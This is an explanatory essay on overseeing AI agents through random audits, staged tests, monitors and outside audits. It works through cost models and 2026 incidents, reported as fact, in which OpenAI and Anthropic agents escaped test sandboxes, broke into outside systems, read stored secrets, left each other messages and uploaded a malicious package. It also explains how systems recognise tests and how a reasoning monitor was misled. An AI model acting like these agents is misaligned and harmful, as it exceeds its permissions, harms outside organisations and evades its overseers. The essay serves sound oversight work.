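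Recognising a test doesn't always make an AI system behave better. METR, an institute that evaluates AI systems, reported in August 2026 that the agents that attacked Hugging Face seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the evaluation's scoring worked. An overseer might therefore see either better or worse behaviour in a test than in ordinary use.

The objection is most serious for staged tests before a system goes into use. If a system with bad intentions recognises every test, passing 1,000 of them is no evidence of how it will behave afterwards. Imperfect recognition also makes tests less informative, but enough of them can still work. Suppose the system mistakes 5% of tests for real work, and then misbehaves in a way that reviewers detect. If its mistakes are independent, 60 tests have about a 95% chance of exposing it. Chen and colleagues likewise find that enough tests can still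 reject bad systems that get some clues about whether they are being tested. If all the tests share one unrealistic detail, however, the system could recognise them all, and running more of them would not help.

A system can also mistake real work for a test and behave well as a result. The company could make this mistake more likely by making its tests resemble real tasks as closely as possible, for instance by basing them on old customer requests.

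Random audits of real work are much less vulnerable. If the company waits until the agents have finished the day's 100,000 tasks and then draws 1,000 of them at random from a protected log, nothing in a task can reveal whether it will be in the sample. An agent may know that the company audits 1% of tasks, but it can't pick out those tasks and behave well only on them.

Random audits can also help the company check whether its staged tests are misleading. Suppose reviewers recognise violations in two of 1,000 staged tests but in 16 of 1,000 audited tasks. Chance would very rarely produce a gap that large if the true rates were equal. The agents may be recognising the tests, or real customers may present more temptations and confusing requests. To separate these explanations, the company could rebuild some audited tasks as tests and see whether the same agents commit the same violations. If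 they comply in the copies but not in the originals, the company should stop relying on the staged tests and base its decisions about permissions on audits of real work.

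## Damage done before the next audit

When a violation continues until someone finds it, more frequent audits reduce the damage done between audits but increase spending on auditing. At some audit rate, the combined loss from damage and spending is lowest.

Suppose a fault occasionally makes the company's agents send a tenth of its refunds, worth $50,000 a day, to the wrong accounts. The log looks normal, so reviewers who read individual tasks don't notice. An auditor has to trace a batch of payments to the people who received them to find the fault. Each trace costs $2,000 and reveals the fault 80% of the time.

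Let λ be the average number of such faults that start each day, which is 0.01 if one appears every 100 days. D is the damage a fault does per day, c is the cost of one audit, and r is the number of audits per day. If the audits come at random at a constant rate, the daily cost has two parts:

1. The audits cost c × r a day.
2. The average wait for an audit is 1/r days, and the average wait for one that recognises the fault is 1/(r × s) days. Each fault therefore does D/(r × s) of damage, and λ faults start each day.

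Daily cost = c × r + λ × D / (r × s)

The total is lowest when the cost of slightly more auditing equals the damage it prevents, which happens when c equals λ × D / (r² × s). Solving for r gives

r = √(λ × D / (c × s))

For the company, r is 0.56, or one audit every 1.8 days. The audits and the damage then cost about $1,120 a day each.

| Average time between audits | Daily cost of audits | Average daily damage | Total |
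|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | $2,000 | $625 | $2,625 |
| 1.8 days | $1,120 | $1,120 | $2,240 |
| 7 days | $290 | $4,375 | $4,660 |
| 30 days | $70 | $18,750 | $18,820 |

The company doesn't need to know λ and D precisely, because auditing half as often as it should would raise the total by only 25%. If a fault did four times as much damage, the company should audit only twice as often. For an accidental fault like this one, evenly spaced audits would be cheaper, at about $1,730 a day, because they shorten the average delay.

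The company could instead use continuous monitoring. A bank might offer to compare the customer's name on every refund with the name on the receiving account for 15 cents a refund, or $1,500 a day for 10,000 refunds. If this exposed every fault immediately, it would save the company about $740 a day compared with audits. At 30 cents a refund, audits would be cheaper.

The formula also assumes that the company stops a fault as soon as it finds it. Each day of delay adds λ × D, or $500, to the average daily cost. A company that usually took four or five days to act would double its total cost, even if it had chosen its audit rate well.

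### Harm that cannot be undone

If an agent publishes customers' private messages, most of the harm may happen within minutes, and an audit the next day can't reverse it. When each violation does all its harm H at once, the daily cost is

c × r + λ × H

When the damage is done before the next audit, audits add to the cost without reducing the damage, so running none costs least. They may still deter a contractor from causing such damage on purpose, but they can't deter a software fault.

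Continuous monitoring is no better if it only raises an alarm afterwards. The company has to check the action before it takes effect. Suppose its agents ask to delete or publish customer data 100 times a day, and one request in 10,000 is a violation. Reviewing each request in advance would cost $400 a day and stop 80% of the violations. This is worth the money if a violation does more than $50,000 of harm on average.

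Damage that spreads falls between these cases. If a fault's daily damage doubles every day, an audit every 1.8 days is too infrequent, because so much damage builds up during the occasional long delay that the average is infinite. The company would have to audit more often than once every 28 hours to keep the average finite.

Audits can help prevent instant harm if they look for the conditions that make it possible. An agent that deletes the customer database might have had permission to do so for months, and a weekly audit of permissions would probably have found the problem in time.

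### How long the 2026 incidents went unnoticed

In 2026, both OpenAI and Anthropic found that AI agents they were testing had broken into other organisations' computers. The companies' reports make it possible to compare when the agents acted with when anyone noticed:

| Incident | When it happened | When the developer found it | What revealed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents took control of an internal software server | 26 June | Alert on 27 June, extent clear on 5 July | Automatic security alert, then an outage |
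| OpenAI's agents reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face | 8–13 July | 19–20 July | Security alert about later activity, then contact with Hugging Face |
| Claude models broke into three organisations' systems | April onwards | 24 July | Search of past test records |
| An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems | January | August | Collecting records for outside investigators |

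In June, OpenAI's monitoring produced an alert within about a day, but the violation continued. According to OpenAI's technical report, responders traced the activity to a cybersecurity test, and the staff on call advised that the test didn't need to stop. Investigators discovered how much control the agents had gained only after the server failed on 4 July. In the refund example, eight days between the alert and a proper response would cost $400,000.

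Some of the warning signs were older. Around 26 May, a team at OpenAI saw agents leaving each other messages and reaching the internet without permission. In early July, the leaders responsible for incident response still didn't know how significant the messages were. OpenAI blocked the routes it knew about and restarted the tests on 7 July, but the agents were back on the internet the next day. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) also describes the earlier signals as a missed warning.

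The agents entered Hugging Face's main systems on 11 July. Hugging Face cut off their access on 13 July, according to *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, and announced the attack on 16 July. On 17 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a worried customer, unaware that its own agents were responsible. It identified the agents as its own on 20 July, nine days after the intrusion began and a week after Hugging Face had ended it.

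Even a fast alert left time for more damage. At 12:03 UTC on 19 July, OpenAI's security tool raised an alarm about agents attacking the company's systems, and staff began stopping the tests at 17:37. In between, the agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the security tool.

Most of these dates come from OpenAI. METR and another research group, Redwood Research, published an independent analysis, but OpenAI had asked them to examine only 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). That period leaves out the June alert, the decision to let the test continue and the response on 19 July.

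Anthropic's delays were much longer, mostly because nobody had looked for incidents. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), staff began searching old test records on 23 July, after OpenAI's disclosure, and found three incidents by the next day. The earliest dated from April, so evidence of it had been available for around three months. Two of the three affected organisations told Anthropic they hadn't noticed anything, and Anthropic hadn't yet reached the third.

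Until then, Anthropic had monitored some high-risk tests live but had generally run automated reviews afterwards on only a sample of records, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). The three incidents involved six of the 141,006 test runs that Anthropic searched in July. A random sample of 1% of those runs would have had a 6% chance of including at least one of the six, and a 10% sample would have had a 47% chance.

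The July search missed a fourth incident because the AI agent used to find the relevant records overlooked some of them. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* reports that this incident, from January, went undiscovered until August. Staff came across it while gathering records for METR's independent investigation.

Auditing promptly might not have prevented much of the harm either. These runs each lasted between 10 and 34 hours, so a daily review would often have come after the attack was over. In one run, Claude uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, a public library of Python software. PyPI's automatic security removed it after about an hour, but by then it had run on 15 real systems.

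In all four Anthropic incidents, a mistake in a partner's test environment had given a model internet access it was not supposed to have. A different audit, one that tested the connection before each run, could have helped much earlier. It would have taken little effort and needed no judgement about the model's behaviour.

### What the companies changed

OpenAI's new monitoring programs read an agent's actions and its *chain of thought*, the reasoning it writes down as it works. OpenAI previously focused this monitoring on the AI systems its staff used for programming. It now aims to cover all internal uses where a model can operate tools, including training and testing.

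OpenAI also set time limits for responding. The system should notify staff within 30 minutes of finding something suspicious, and the most serious alerts go to people on call day and night. If they can't establish within another 30 minutes that an alert is false, they should pause the activity. In June, staff let a suspicious test continue, but under the new policy they should stop it if any doubt remains. Some false alarms will therefore interrupt legitimate work.

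In the refund example, an hour's delay would cost about $2,100 per fault, compared with $400,000 for eight days. But when OpenAI published its report in August, it was still building a way to shut tests down automatically if nobody answered an alert.

OpenAI says its new monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. The claim is plausible, but the company was judging its monitors on an incident it already understood. The June alert also shows that an early warning helps only if someone acts on it.

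Anthropic built a program that checks for attempts to escape a test environment or use an unexpected internet connection. It blocks the action before it happens, ends the task and alerts a person, so it can prevent harm that a later audit couldn't undo. In its riskier training environments, Anthropic uses a similar program that it adapted to avoid teaching models to evade it. The company also expanded its reviews of past activity to cover most internal use of its most advanced agents.

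Outside organisations that test unreleased Claude models with reduced safeguards now have to follow new practices. They should confirm before every evaluation that the test environment is sealed, tell the model what it may and may not access, and monitor its actions and network traffic live. They should also check that each task is solvable, because agents often look for forbidden routes when the permitted ones don't work.

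More monitoring will produce more alerts for people to judge. Anthropic's automated monitors flagged some flawed training environments, but human reviewers dismissed the alerts as false positives, so those environments stayed in use longer than they should have. The company is tightening the rules for dismissing an alert.

### Auditing what the monitor passed

An automatic monitor that uses little compute can check every action while people audit a random sample of the actions it passed. The monitor finds most violations quickly, and the audits find some of the others and let people estimate how many it misses.

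The savings depend on the monitor's price. If the bank's name check, at 15 cents a refund, caught only 90% of faults, the company would still need to trace payments about every six days to find the rest. Those audits, and the damage done before they found the faults, would cost about $710 a day. Adding $1,500 for the monitor would bring the total to $2,210, slightly less than the $2,240 for audits alone. If the check cost 3 cents a refund, the total would be about $1,010.

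To measure how many violations a monitor misses, suppose that the company's 100,000 daily tasks again contain 2,000 violations. An automatic scanner flags about 2,600 tasks a day. The company can estimate its miss rate in four steps:

1. Reviewers check the flagged tasks. After allowing for the violations that they fail to recognise, they estimate that 1,600 of the flagged tasks are violations.
2. They also audit 1,000 tasks a day drawn at random from the 97,400 that the scanner passed. In a week, they recognise 23 violations.
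3. Dividing 23 by the sensitivity of 0.8 gives about 29 violations in 7,000 tasks, which corresponds to about 400 a day among all the tasks that passed.
4. The scanner therefore misses about 400 of 2,000 violations, or 20%. Allowing for chance, the true miss rate is probably between 13% and 26%.

Testing the scanner this way works much less well when violations are rare. If the tasks contain 50 violations a day and the scanner misses ten, reviewers would find one missed violation about every 12 days. By the rule of three, a week with no finds would still be consistent with more than 50 missed violations a day. To test the scanner faster, the company would have to plant known violations. OpenAI plans something similar with automatic probes that regularly test its security controls.

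Anthropic's largest search shows the same limit. According to its assessment of the four incidents, Anthropic scanned about 481 million records for signs of internet access after discovering the January incident. Claude then reviewed the 9.2 million records the scan flagged. The search found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

People could audit a random sample of the other 472 million records to see what the first scan missed. If 3,000 careful audits found nothing, up to 0.1% of the records, or about 472,000, could still contain a problem. Random audits could therefore show that the scan wasn't missing incidents on a large scale, but they couldn't show that it had caught every one.

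An audit also has to use evidence that could contradict the monitor. Anthropic took the three incidents it had first reported and used them to test a monitor that reads models' reasoning. The monitor caught two but missed the one in which Claude Mythos 5 uploaded the malicious package. The model had repeatedly written that its environment was a simulation, which led the monitor to conclude that no real harm was occurring. An auditor who relied on the same reasoning might make the same mistake, but checking the network records could reveal that the package had reached the real PyPI.

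Anthropic's other monitors did better: the new blocking monitors reliably caught the behaviour, and the safeguards on one of its released models would have stopped all three incidents. A less specialised safeguard for autonomous work would have stopped two. These are retrospective tests on very few cases, but they support using several monitors that use different evidence.

A monitor can also stop covering something without anyone noticing. According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic disclosed in its August 2026 risk report an eleven-month gap in a classifier, a program that sorts harmful requests from harmless ones. The gap concerned risks from known kinds of chemical and biological weapons. To find such gaps, auditors should sample from a complete list of what the system did, as they would to find unlogged refunds.

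### What people see when they check an agent's work

*The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026) draws on fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory that tests how well AI agents do ordinary research tasks. The staff set an agent a task, let it finish without watching it continuously, and then examine the results and the records of its work.

In one task, an agent had to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and off. It should have calculated an average for each fly and then averaged those across the group, but it used one fly to represent the whole group. That fly happened to move at nearly the average speed, so the results fell within the accepted range. Only an audit of the agent's steps revealed the mistake.

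A company that audited only results would have the same problem. An agent might guess the right refund without checking the customer's order, and its guesses could become expensive as soon as prices changed.

Auditing every step takes much longer. Passi and Singh describe a test in which five cooperating agents had to find which two American cities where presidents were born are farthest apart from west to east. The agents exchanged 90 messages totaling 7,230 words. A reviewer would need about half an hour to read them at a normal speed, but the company's $4 pays for only five minutes. If the company's agents kept records of that length, $4,000 a day would pay for about 170 audits instead of 1,000.

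An agent's own summary would be quicker to read, but it is a weak safeguard. Live monitoring gives people the same large amount of information with less time to understand it. An agent can also pause and ask for approval, but a person who can't tell what it has done so far has little basis for deciding.

The laboratory's lead researcher found a quicker check for one task, in which an agent had to identify when a fly's legs were on the ground and when they were moving. A walking fly's left and right front legs alternate, so their lines on a graph should rise and fall in turn. If they don't, something has gone wrong, and the researcher can see it before the agent continues.

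The graph doesn't reveal every error. One programming language used in the work numbers video frames from zero and another from one. An agent that overlooks the difference will attach every label to the wrong frame, and the graph will still look normal. It is therefore useful to monitor every run with a simple check like the graph and to audit some runs more slowly for mistakes the graph can't show.

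These observations come from close study of a few cases, so they can't show how often each kind of oversight fails. They do suggest that whether a reviewer catches a problem depends on what the records contain and how quickly someone can understand them, as well as on how carefully the reviewer reads.

### Outside checks on AI developers

Laws and voluntary commitments now add checks on the developers themselves. Illinois will require annual audits from 2028. The EU's AI Act requires *post-market monitoring*, which means that providers of high-risk AI systems must keep collecting information about how the systems perform once customers can use them. OpenAI and Anthropic have promised to give independent evaluators much the same access as employees. Bodkin and colleagues propose auditing whether researchers understand their own work.

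| Form of oversight | What it is best placed to notice | How soon |
|---|---|---|
| Annual audit | Lasting faults, such as a monitor that isn't running | Six months on average, up to a year |
| Post-market monitoring | Failures in systems that customers already use | Depends on the provider's monitoring plan |
| Embedded evaluators | Warning signs that different teams have seen but not connected | Possibly within days |
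| Audits of researchers' understanding | Teams that can't explain what their AI systems have built | Weeks or months |

An annual audit is poorly suited to catching brief incidents. Auditors who visited on one random day of the year and checked only current conditions would have about a 3% chance of arriving during the 12 days between 8 July, when OpenAI's agents regained internet access, and 20 July. They would have a 92% chance of arriving during an eleven-month gap in a classifier. Auditors who examined past records could also find incidents that had ended, but by then the harm might be months old.

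Post-market monitoring would probably have missed most of the activity in the 2026 incidents, because that activity happened in developers' own tests. Bodkin and colleagues point out that rules that apply only after public release don't cover the risks of using unreleased models inside a company. The model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face attack was a research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release.

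Embedded evaluators could notice problems much sooner if they know where to look and can choose what to examine. An evaluator who had heard about the agents' messages in May might have recognised their importance when the security alert came in June. Outside scrutiny can also prompt a developer to look harder, as when Anthropic found its January incident while preparing records for METR.

Evaluators' access matters as much as their presence. Anthropic's agreement gives METR records from beyond the dates of the incidents and lets employees share confidential information with it. The agreement initially runs for eight weeks and may be extended, so it is an investigation of past events and can't replace a permanent evaluator. METR and Redwood's review of OpenAI was limited to one week, which shows how much a developer can leave out by setting the scope.

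### Testing whether researchers understand their work

AI systems now write so much of the code used to build new AI systems that people may approve work they don't understand. In a *comprehension audit*, independent auditors choose a piece of research, such as an experiment or a change to a model's training, and question the people responsible for it.

The auditors prepare without telling the researchers, then call a meeting at short notice so they have little time to cram. The researchers must explain how the work was designed, what the software does and why they made the main decisions. They may use AI to find and display documents, but not to answer questions. They don't have to explain everything a model does, since nobody in the field can yet do that.

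If the researchers fail, the developer must pause any release that depends on the work until the researchers can show that they understand it. Repeated failures would suspend the whole unit's permission to release anything. The researchers would face no disciplinary action, which should make them more willing to admit what they don't know, but the threat to the release would still give them a reason to prepare.

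Bodkin and colleagues calculate how many random audits would expose at least one failure. If a quarter of the work would fail, 17 audits give a 99% chance of finding a failure. If those audits were spread over three months, the first failure would appear after about three weeks on average. If only 5% of the work would fail, a 99% chance would require 90 audits, and at the original rate of auditing the first failure would appear after about three and a half months on average. If auditors recognised a lack of understanding only 80% of the time, the first case would require 21 audits instead of 17.

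Bodkin and colleagues studied public AI projects from 224 organisations to see whether human review is already weakening. Between early 2024 and the second quarter of 2026, the amount of code that regular contributors submitted rose by a median of 183%. Reviewers' comments per thousand lines fell to 36% of their earlier level for code with signs of AI use and to 46% for other code. These figures could mean that reviewers write about as many comments as before but spread them over almost three times as much code.

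Reviewers who leave fewer comments per line don't necessarily understand the code less, since some AI-written code may need little comment. Leading developers may also work differently from public projects. An audit would measure understanding more directly, although articulate researchers could still hide gaps in their understanding from an inexperienced auditor.

Comprehension audits might expose a mistake that makes it possible for an agent to attack another company, though they wouldn't detect the attack itself. Anthropic and its partner were both wrong about whether a test environment had internet access. An auditor who asked the people responsible to explain the network and show how they knew it was sealed might have found the mistake before any model used the environment.

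No leading developer has yet tried these audits. Bodkin and colleagues suggest a pilot in which a developer would review and respond to the findings without promising to pause any work. The pilot would show how long the audits take and whether different auditors reach the same verdict, but not whether a developer would delay a valuable release because its researchers couldn't explain how part of it worked.
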